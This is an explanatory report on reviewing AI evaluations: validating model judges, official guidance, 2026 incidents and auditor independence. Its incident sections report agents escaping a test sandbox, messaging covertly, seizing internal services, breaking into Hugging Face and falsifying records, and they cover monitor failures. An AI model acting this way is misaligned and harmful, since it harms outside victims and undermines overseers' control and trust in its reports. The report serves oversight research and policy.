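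Dubois and colleagues report that their AI scanner detected refusals with an F1 score of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that are flagged. The figure needs some caution, partly because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The researchers also revised their definitions after the comparison revealed a gap in them, then tested the scanner against the same human labels again, so the second result may look better than it would on new transcripts. Refusals are also easier to recognise than behaviours such as subtle manipulation.

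The paper leaves people with a good deal of work. They should read some transcripts in full before building a scanner, including transcripts of runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly. For subjective questions such as harmfulness, several people should label the validation set, ideally without knowing the scanner's answers. If the scanner reports only the cases it detects, people also have to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag to estimate how many cases it misses.

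Changing the model that reviews evaluations means repeating the validation, and *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) illustrates why. The paper follows the seven steps to find answers that don't fit the reasoning a model wrote beforehand. It tested three models as the scanner and found that the choice had significant consequences. It then used one scanner for all the models it studied, so that every measurement was on the same scale. This makes comparisons fairer, provided the scanner isn't more lenient towards some models than others. Dubois and colleagues warn that model judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

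### What official guidance asks of people

Some of the official guidance is still in draft. NIST published the first draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The international network's later document still refers to that draft. NIST took comments on AI 200-2, its more general draft on the TEVV-Athlon method, until 6 October 2026.

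AI 800-2 describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton ask NIST to treat it instead as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluations of agents. They had a language model check transcripts from a simulated customer service desk against fixed rules, quote the evidence for each violation and rate its severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which nobody could have learned from the accuracy scores. A customer or regulator could repeat such a check only with access to the transcripts.

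The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading. Otherwise they may end up measuring whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a machine can more easily check whether a chatbot mentioned a doctor than whether it made a frightened person likely to call one. The Network also tells evaluators to keep the logs of the AI judge, so that someone can later see why it graded an answer as it did.

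Validating automatic scores on a representative sample, as the Network advises, works well for common behaviour. It even allows a correction of the overall result by a method called prediction-powered inference, which the Network mentions. Suppose that a judge flags 4% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 500, people mark 6% as unsafe and the judge flags 4.4%. Then

corrected share = 4% + (6% − 4.4%) = 5.6%.

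The correction improves the estimate of how many answers are unsafe, but it doesn't show which ones the judge missed.

A representative sample is nearly useless for measuring a judge's recall on rare problems. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious problem, a random sample of 300 will usually contain none. The evaluator can then measure how often the judge raises false alarms, but not how often it misses real problems. Dubois and colleagues offer a better solution, which is to sample from every category of the rubric and, if a category is too rare, to collect more data or create artificial examples.

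The Network's document is also limited in scope. It excludes the interpretation of results and mostly defers to other guidance on testing agents, trying to break safeguards and testing how models tend to behave. It therefore covers much of the work that is easiest to automate but little of what needs the most judgement.

### Why 92% agreement can mean little

A developer might report that its model judge agrees with people on 92% of outputs. That could describe the following result for 1,000 outputs:

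| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mark it unsafe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| People mark it safe | 40 | 910 | 950 |

People and the judge agree on 920 outputs, but 910 of these are harmless. A judge that never flagged anything would do better, with 95% agreement. Two raters who each flagged 5% of the outputs at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%, so Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure from the example of the two doctors, is

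kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16.

The judge's recall is 10 ÷ 50 = 20%, so it misses four out of five unsafe outputs. Four out of five of its warnings are also false alarms.

Kappa can also make a good judge look unreliable. Suppose a judge catches every unsafe output and wrongly flags 0.8% of the safe ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, its kappa is 0.99. If only two are unsafe, it flags those two and eight safe ones, and its kappa drops to 0.33, even though its error rates haven't changed.

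*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. One model judge reached a kappa of 0.85 against human labels for one kind of violation, but about zero for two others, even though raw agreement was high. The paper attributes the near-zero values largely to how rare those violations were. This is only partly reassuring, because the few disagreements concerned the rare violations that the judge was supposed to find.

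*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags and the share of safe outputs that it passes. In the table, this gives (20% + 95.8%) ÷ 2 ≈ 58%, while a judge that flags nothing gets 50%. Balanced accuracy is a better headline figure than raw agreement, but reporting both shares separately is clearer for safety decisions, since a missed danger and a false alarm seldom matter equally.

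Model judges also need separate agreement figures for each kind of problem. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) compares three model judges with a consensus of human raters on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Overall agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, which is respectable for a difficult subject. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria, such as whether the reply validated a delusion or failed to refer the user to help. A developer that published only the overall figure would hide the fact that one of its judges was unreliable on a particular criterion.

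### What selection by a model can gain

A good scanner can save an enormous amount of reading. The reviewer of the medical chatbot had 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which contained a serious problem, and reading 300 at random gave her only a 19% chance of finding even one. Now a model first goes through all of them, catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless transcripts. It leaves her with

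10 × 0.90 + 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 209 transcripts.

If she recognises 70% of the serious problems she sees, she finds

10 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 6 problems.

If a model flags about 200 transcripts, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each can read them all in about 17 hours. About one in 23 contains a real problem, so she finds about nine. Finding nine by reading transcripts at random, where only one in 1,000 contains a problem, would take her about 750 hours on average. Reading the flagged transcripts is also less monotonous because she finds problems more often. However, most of the flags are false, and she may get used to dismissing them.

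Multiplying 0.90 by 0.70 assumes that the reviewer and the model make their mistakes independently, but this matters little here. The reviewer would recognise seven of the 10 problems if she saw them all. The model shows her only nine, so she finds seven if the missing problem is one she would have overlooked anyway, and six otherwise.

Whether the 10 problems are independent matters far more. If they are all dangerous doses for children, the model may recognise all of them as dangerous or none, and so may the reviewer. With the same percentages, she then has a 63% chance of finding all 10 and a 37% chance of finding none.

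The 90% figure is itself uncertain. If it comes from a test in which the model caught nine of ten known problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%.

An evaluator can tell the model to flag more transcripts. If it caught 99% of the problems and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, the reviewer would have 1,009 transcripts to read. She would find about seven problems instead of six, but would have to work 67 more hours. The extra work may be worthwhile for a medical chatbot but not for a film recommender. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators who look for rare safety incidents to focus on avoiding misses, because people can easily check a small number of flagged cases by hand.

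### Shared blind spots

A model judge may fail on the same cases as the model it judges. For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose because that mistake is common online, a judge trained on similar text may rate the dose as safe.

There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this is especially true of accurate models and of models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance among three wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable. People may therefore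 come to rely more on AI judges as those judges become less useful as an independent check.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right in 91–93% of cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

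3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

The three judges came from different companies, but their errors were evidently not independent. On a second set of responses, this one about safety, the judges were right only 71% of the time and their errors were slightly more correlated.

Adding weaker models can make a panel more diverse. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges on the first set doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate on that set than the original three models' vote (91.5% against 93.3%), though it was more accurate on the safety set (71.3% against 68.0%). Diversity therefore helps in judging how much weight to give a panel's agreement, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions.

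None of these experiments tested transcript review, and the objection probably applies to some parts of it more than others. CAISI's reviewers could compare an agent's actions with the intended solution, so they didn't need to be able to solve the task themselves. Simple software can often determine from the log whether an agent opened a forbidden web page. A judge's blind spots matter more when it has to decide whether advice is dangerous or an argument is manipulative, because it relies on the same kind of knowledge as the model under review.

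Pilditch and colleagues are concerned that an analyst can make a series of reasonable choices about the judge, the rubric and the unit of analysis, and still reach a finding that nobody else would reproduce. The judge also produces more text for somebody to check. They warn of "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

Transect, software developed by Pilditch and colleagues, divides a run into phases, labels each one and links every label to the original messages, so readers can check the labels and disagree with them. In one long research run, the labels showed plenty of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to develop hypotheses. Transect also records which model made each judgement and whether repeated judgements agreed, though Pilditch and colleagues point out that consistent labels can still be wrong.

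The case for model judges is strong despite these problems. People share blind spots too, and nobody can spend two years reading the results of one evaluation. A model also applies the same rubric to the last transcript as to the first, whereas human code reviewers found more bugs in the files they saw first. But this consistency also means that a scanner that doesn't recognise one kind of problem may miss it in all 10,000 transcripts.

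A small amount of human reading can reveal the largest gaps in the model's review. The chatbot's reviewer needed 25 hours to read 300 random transcripts. If she spends 17 of those hours on transcripts the model flagged, she has time for about 90 that it did not flag. If the model overlooks a kind of problem that occurs in 3% of the unflagged transcripts, she has an 85% chance of noticing at least one example. If the problem occurs in only one in 1,000, her chance falls to 6%, and planted examples would be a better test.

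Neither method helps much if the model under test also helped write or repair the test. A mistake in the grading code could then raise or lower every score while the transcripts look normal. Someone has to read that code too, preferably before the first run and with a judge from another developer as a second check. A developer that lets a new model work on its own evaluation should at least disclose this and state who checked the changes.

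## What happened when evaluations ran without enough human supervision?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Reviewing an evaluation after it ends cannot prevent such harm, so tests of capable agents also need operational oversight by people who watch each test as it runs and can stop it.

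### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test measured the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, which makes sense in a capability test but leaves more for the supervisors to do.

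Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the likely source. It made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's staff and security software had noticed parts of the agents' behaviour much earlier:

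| Date | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and using the internet where OpenAI had forbidden it | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
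| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

In the incident in the last row, hours passed after the alert before the first run was stopped. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computer clusters.

OpenAI also has language models that monitor its agents' written reasoning. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it did not run these monitors on these evaluations. It had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and on many training runs. That left only security software to monitor the evaluations, and such software can detect odd network traffic but reveals little about what an agent is trying to do.

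### What OpenAI's account leaves open

OpenAI's statement says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report, published the same day, says only that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI has established that its people saw signs of trouble, that the tests continued, and that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were. It has not explained why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June. One plausible reason is that the test required hacking, so an engineer who traced suspicious activity to it would have had an innocent explanation. It is also unclear whether the team that saw the messages in May told anyone who could have stopped the tests.

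I infer from the timeline that different teams each knew only part of what had happened. One team had seen the messages, another had a network alert and a third had a broken service. OpenAI's remark that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual safety or security categories supports this inference.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent at OpenAI on behalf of METR, studying what the agents did and why. OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies were out of scope, so the account of who saw what inside the company comes from OpenAI alone.

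### Records that nobody read in time

Wijk and colleagues received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts. Investigators could use these records to reconstruct the attack in August, but the attack was not stopped in July because nobody with the power to intervene was reading them.

No one could have read all 70,000 items as they came in, because the agents sent about nine a minute, day and night, for a little over five days. Even afterwards, the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

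A supervisor would not have needed to read everything, however. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 took part in the forbidden exchange. If there were 30,000 in total, then 4% took part, and the chance that a random sample of 50 transcripts includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87%.

The share was lower in the first two days, since many agents joined on 10 and 11 July. Still, agents that should have been isolated were openly writing to each other, which is far easier to recognise than a subtly wrong medical answer. A few people reading samples every day would have had a fair chance of seeing this before the attack, though they would also have needed to know whom to tell.

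Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements may be true, since an unaltered log can contain misleading entries. Either way, a supervisor should not rely only on an agent's account of its own actions.

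### A fault in the test itself

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and the test's creators have said that some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents that couldn't solve a task honestly kept looking for ways to cheat, which led to the attack.

Faulty tasks in SWE-bench made scores unreliable. In this case, faulty tasks probably contributed to actual harm, which is a further reason for someone to review a test before it runs. Removing every unsolved task could also discard some that are only very hard, and those reveal the most about dangerous skills. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop is probably better. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models in training for reporting broken tasks.

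### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning runs that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and the use of tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

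The second rule is the more important change for human oversight. On 27 June, a run continued because staff saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule requires staff to justify letting a run continue. But if nobody answers the page, the run still continues, and OpenAI is only now building software that would end it.

If both deadlines are met, at most an hour passes between detection and a pause. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold to wide administrative access. A pause within an hour of detection would probably have limited the damage, though it might not have prevented the first break-in.

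OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. The estimate also assumes that someone would have acted on the alert, which did not happen in June.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, provides some background. The test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding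 between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, but the models had been led to believe they were in an offline simulation.

At least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure. The dates don't show when Anthropic first noticed the problem, or whether one of the victims noticed it earlier. Anthropic was able to trace the problem back to April, which suggests it had kept usable records.

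Reading those records during the tests might not have helped much, because a reviewer who also believed that the machines were offline would have thought the model was attacking simulated targets, as intended. The easiest safeguard would have been to spend a minute before the first run trying to open an ordinary website from a test machine. Two organisations shared the responsibility, and each may have assumed that the other had checked, like the two overseers in the Dagstuhl seminar's hiring example. This is a guess, since the misunderstanding could have arisen in other ways.

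TechRadar mentions a later case in which an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip on 18 July. It went undetected for 72 days.

### How far the two cases can be generalised

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. TechRadar counts about 30 disclosed cases from four developers between July and October, and says roughly half reached an outside party.

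None of these figures is a failure rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ran without trouble. Better supervision might not have prevented every incident. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown software weaknesses, and their training had rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack. The OpenAI case does support the narrower claim that more monitoring would have been of little use unless the people who saw the early signs could interpret them, report them and get the run stopped.

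### The October 2026 practices

The US agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published guidance on such incidents on 16 October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The title uses "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order has told federal agencies to write that term, or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence".

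The agencies define an **SI control incident** as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or safeguards an operator uses to limit the task or "to ensure human oversight". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

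OpenAI's case fits this definition, arguably from late May, when agents were already breaking the rules by using the internet. Anthropic's case is harder to classify. If the testers' instructions covered the targets that the models attacked, the models followed instructions and the failure was the testers'. But according to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness caused by human error.

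Several of the practices concern people.

The organisation carries out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the work starts or resumes only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. This is more specific than the AI RMF, which makes executives responsible for risk decisions but doesn't require their approval for each start or restart. One assessment can cover several runs, which saves work but can leave leaders relying on outdated information.

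OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the limits of such approval. An executive who knew only that engineers had repaired the damaged service could have been sincerely satisfied. The agencies also recommend checking before a restart that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. The controls might well have passed a replay of the June events, because the agents found a different way out the day after the restart. But the replay could have revealed that no monitor was reading the agents' messages.

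**Outside auditors.** Organisations should work with independent external auditors and evaluators to assess their controls, monitoring and detection of incidents. That would include the internal processes that METR's investigators did not examine. (Whether such evaluators should work inside the company, and whether the law should require audits, are questions about independence.)

Drills, a severity scale for incidents and channels for reporting problems belong to the same stage of preparation. A useful drill would repeat the 27 June alert without warning and record whether the on-call staff stop the run. Some drills should take place outside working hours, because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, the last one shortly after 5 a.m. in California.

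Organisations should have shutdown policies that automatically stop affected runs and pause similar agents when unintended activity occurs, a control fails, or a monitor breaks down or is tampered with. People then make part of the decision when they write the policy, rather than during a crisis. After a shutdown, staff mainly decide whether to restart, and they document that decision and the remaining risk. During the investigation, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them to reduce the risk of shared blind spots.

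Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including third parties that were not the final target. They should meet their legal duties to report, and then voluntarily share details of incidents and near misses with NSA and NIST's testing centre (formerly CAISI). Where appropriate, they should also inform the public as early as feasible. If OpenAI had treated the events of May and June this way, other developers might have learned of the danger before July.

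The TechRadar writer, who sells security services to potential victims, objects that the practices are written for developers, although none of the outside victims on his list was training or testing such an agent when it was hit. His point about the intended audience is fair, but the duty to notify affected parties addresses part of his concern. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect courts and customers to use the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, even though the practices are voluntary.

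### NIST's wider revision of its incident guidance

The October practices cover training and evaluation. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. It set out these plans in Internal Report 8621, which it announced on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The workshop took place on 14 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and had more than 400 participants.

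According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. Part B would matter for a medical chatbot that recommends dangerous doses, because the chatbot could hurt someone without anyone breaking into it.

Participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond, which is an argument for automatic shutdown. They also wanted better evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators can't count on reproducing an incident and depend on the original records. But those records may contain private information. NIST hasn't yet worked out how long organisations should keep them or who may read them, and its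 plans have no deadlines.

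## Who should do the reviewing, and how independent must they be?

A reviewer needs enough access to an AI system to find its problems and enough independence from the developer to report them. The developer's staff have the most access, but they work for people who want to release the product. Outsiders can object more freely, though they often see only what the developer agrees to show them. Neither the laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 nor that year's White House accord gives an outside reviewer the power to stop a release.

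### Four arrangements

**The developer's own separate team** can read every log, question the engineers and start work while the model is still in training. NIST's Measure 1.3 accepts its members as assessors if they weren't front-line developers. However, executives set the team's budget and can overrule it. Illinois will bar developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing safety risks who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This protection doesn't require the company to wait for a reviewer's approval.

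**A reviewer hired by the developer**, such as a consultancy or a nonprofit, gets its access and powers from the contract. The contract can grant full access, a right to publish and even a veto, or it can limit the reviewer to two weeks with a finished model and require confidentiality.

**A licensed or registered auditor** is usually also hired and paid by the developer, but a public body decides who may do the work and can exclude an auditor who does it dishonestly.

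**A government institute**, such as CAISI in the United States or AISI in Britain, doesn't depend on developers for business. But in the United States it does need their cooperation. Latham & Watkins report that the review process for new frontier models, which President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026, is voluntary. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself and, where necessary, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. An institute is also less independent of its own government than of the developers. The White House could instruct NIST to revise the AI RMF, and could presumably also put pressure on CAISI, which is part of NIST.

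| | Own team | Hired reviewer | Licensed or registered auditor | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything, from the start | Set by contract | Set by law or contract | Voluntary in the US; the EU can demand it |
| Expertise | Knows the system best, but shares its makers' assumptions | Often specialised | Must meet official criteria, where these exist | Depends on budget and recruitment |
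| Who pays | Developer | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Taxpayers |
| Power to stop a release | Only if executives grant it | Only if the contract grants it | None under the new state laws | None in the voluntary US process; some in the EU |
| Publication | Developer decides | Set by contract | Depends on the law | Institute decides, within its agreements |

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, some police biometric systems also need an assessment by a public authority before release.

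### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

Suppose a developer's team and an outside reviewer each miss 30% of the problems in an evaluation. As in the certification example, both miss only 9% if their misses are independent. In general, the share depends on the correlation *r* between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same problems:

share that both miss = 0.30² + *r* × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.09 + 0.21*r*.

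At a correlation of *r* = 0.5, 19.5 of 100 problems remain after both reviews. The first reviewer alone would have left 30, so the second removes 10.5, half of the 21 they would remove if *r* were 0.

Shared training and shared data raise *r*. A shared employer also raises it, because colleagues pick up each other's assumptions about what the system can do.

The formula also shows when to prefer a weaker reviewer. An outsider who misses half of all problems, but independently of the developer's team, leaves 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% of problems undetected, compared with 19.5% for a more skilled reviewer with the same background as the team. The outsider could miss up to 65% before losing this advantage. But an outsider who sees only a summary might well miss 80%, which would leave 24% undetected, so independence doesn't make up for poor access.

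The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 between three leading AI judges, but that figure may not apply to people. Using a reviewer from a separate organization does not guarantee a low *r* either. Anthropic's misconfigured tests went ahead even though an outside partner was involved.

Financial dependence affects what reviewers report, because a reviewer who fears losing a client may find a problem and then tone it down. If an outside reviewer finds 70% of the problems but reports only 60% of those, the developer learns of 42%. Suppose an earlier review also caught 70%. Even if the two reviews miss problems independently, about 17 of 100 problems then remain unknown to the developer, instead of 9.

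The independence requirements in the new state laws cover financial and organisational ties. Two auditors could meet all of them and still miss the same problems.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

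The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

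The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but it sets its own risk thresholds. A company that sets a lax threshold and stays within it could therefore get a good report, much as a company with a dangerous model could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The audit is also annual, so customers may use a model for months before the auditor examines how the company approved it.

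The auditor's report could still show whether internal reviewers have any influence, because the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". A good auditor could use this assessment to record, for example, that the head of safety objected to a release and received no response.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe and justify what it removed. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full one. Officials may therefore have trouble checking whether a company has removed a finding because it was embarrassing.

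Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, so executives may worry more about the published report than about the fine.

### California's rules for auditors

California took a different approach. Two laws that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one.

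*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that a state agency designates because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending a designation. It must consider whether an auditor has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. As in Illinois, the company may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

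The law states that no one has to undergo an audit before releasing a system. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Designated auditors must report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish the findings of individual audits.

Developers do get one possible incentive to pay for audits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, it is relevant, though not conclusive, that an audit followed a recognised standard. But the provision refers to an audit being performed, and a company could ignore the findings. A court would presumably want to know what the company did about them.

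The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer or carry out an audit covered by the law without being registered. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

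An earlier version would have banned auditors from working for an audited company in the 12 months before and after the audit. The digest of the final version mentions a ban only on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. The looser rule keeps more experts available, but an auditor who hopes to work for the developer after the audit has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards audit requirements. If she is right, their main effect will be to have qualified auditors ready when a legislature makes audits compulsory.

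### The White House accord and the EU code of practice

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The companies promise four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes from the text:

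1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company remedies "any issues identified".

The fourth layer is the most promising, because it gives the findings to people who outrank the product managers. A board committee that took its task seriously could delay a release until the company had fixed a fault. But the quoted commitments don't mention stopping a release or guarantee that anyone outside the company will see the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method, though they plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Each company can therefore choose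 its own auditor and, for now, its own testing method.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary as well, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. In the second case, they must consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The outside review, or the lack of one, therefore feeds into the release decision, which the developer still makes.

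| Rule | Does a review have to take place? | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | Only indirectly, through publicity, penalties and later releases |
| California SB 813 | No | Only if the developer hires an auditor and listens |
| California AB 1405 | No; it governs who may audit | No provision for this |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally enforceable | Yes, if the board committee uses its authority |
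| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Yes, but the developer weighs the findings |

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged the same. These "embedded evaluators" are hired or invited reviewers, but they can follow a model through its development instead of receiving it at the end.

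Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the timing matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the model may already have done harm inside the company. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a test of the model alone cannot reveal them. Apollo, an evaluation organisation, had an interest in this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the argument, because one of the models involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a pre-release test would not have covered it.

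On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions.

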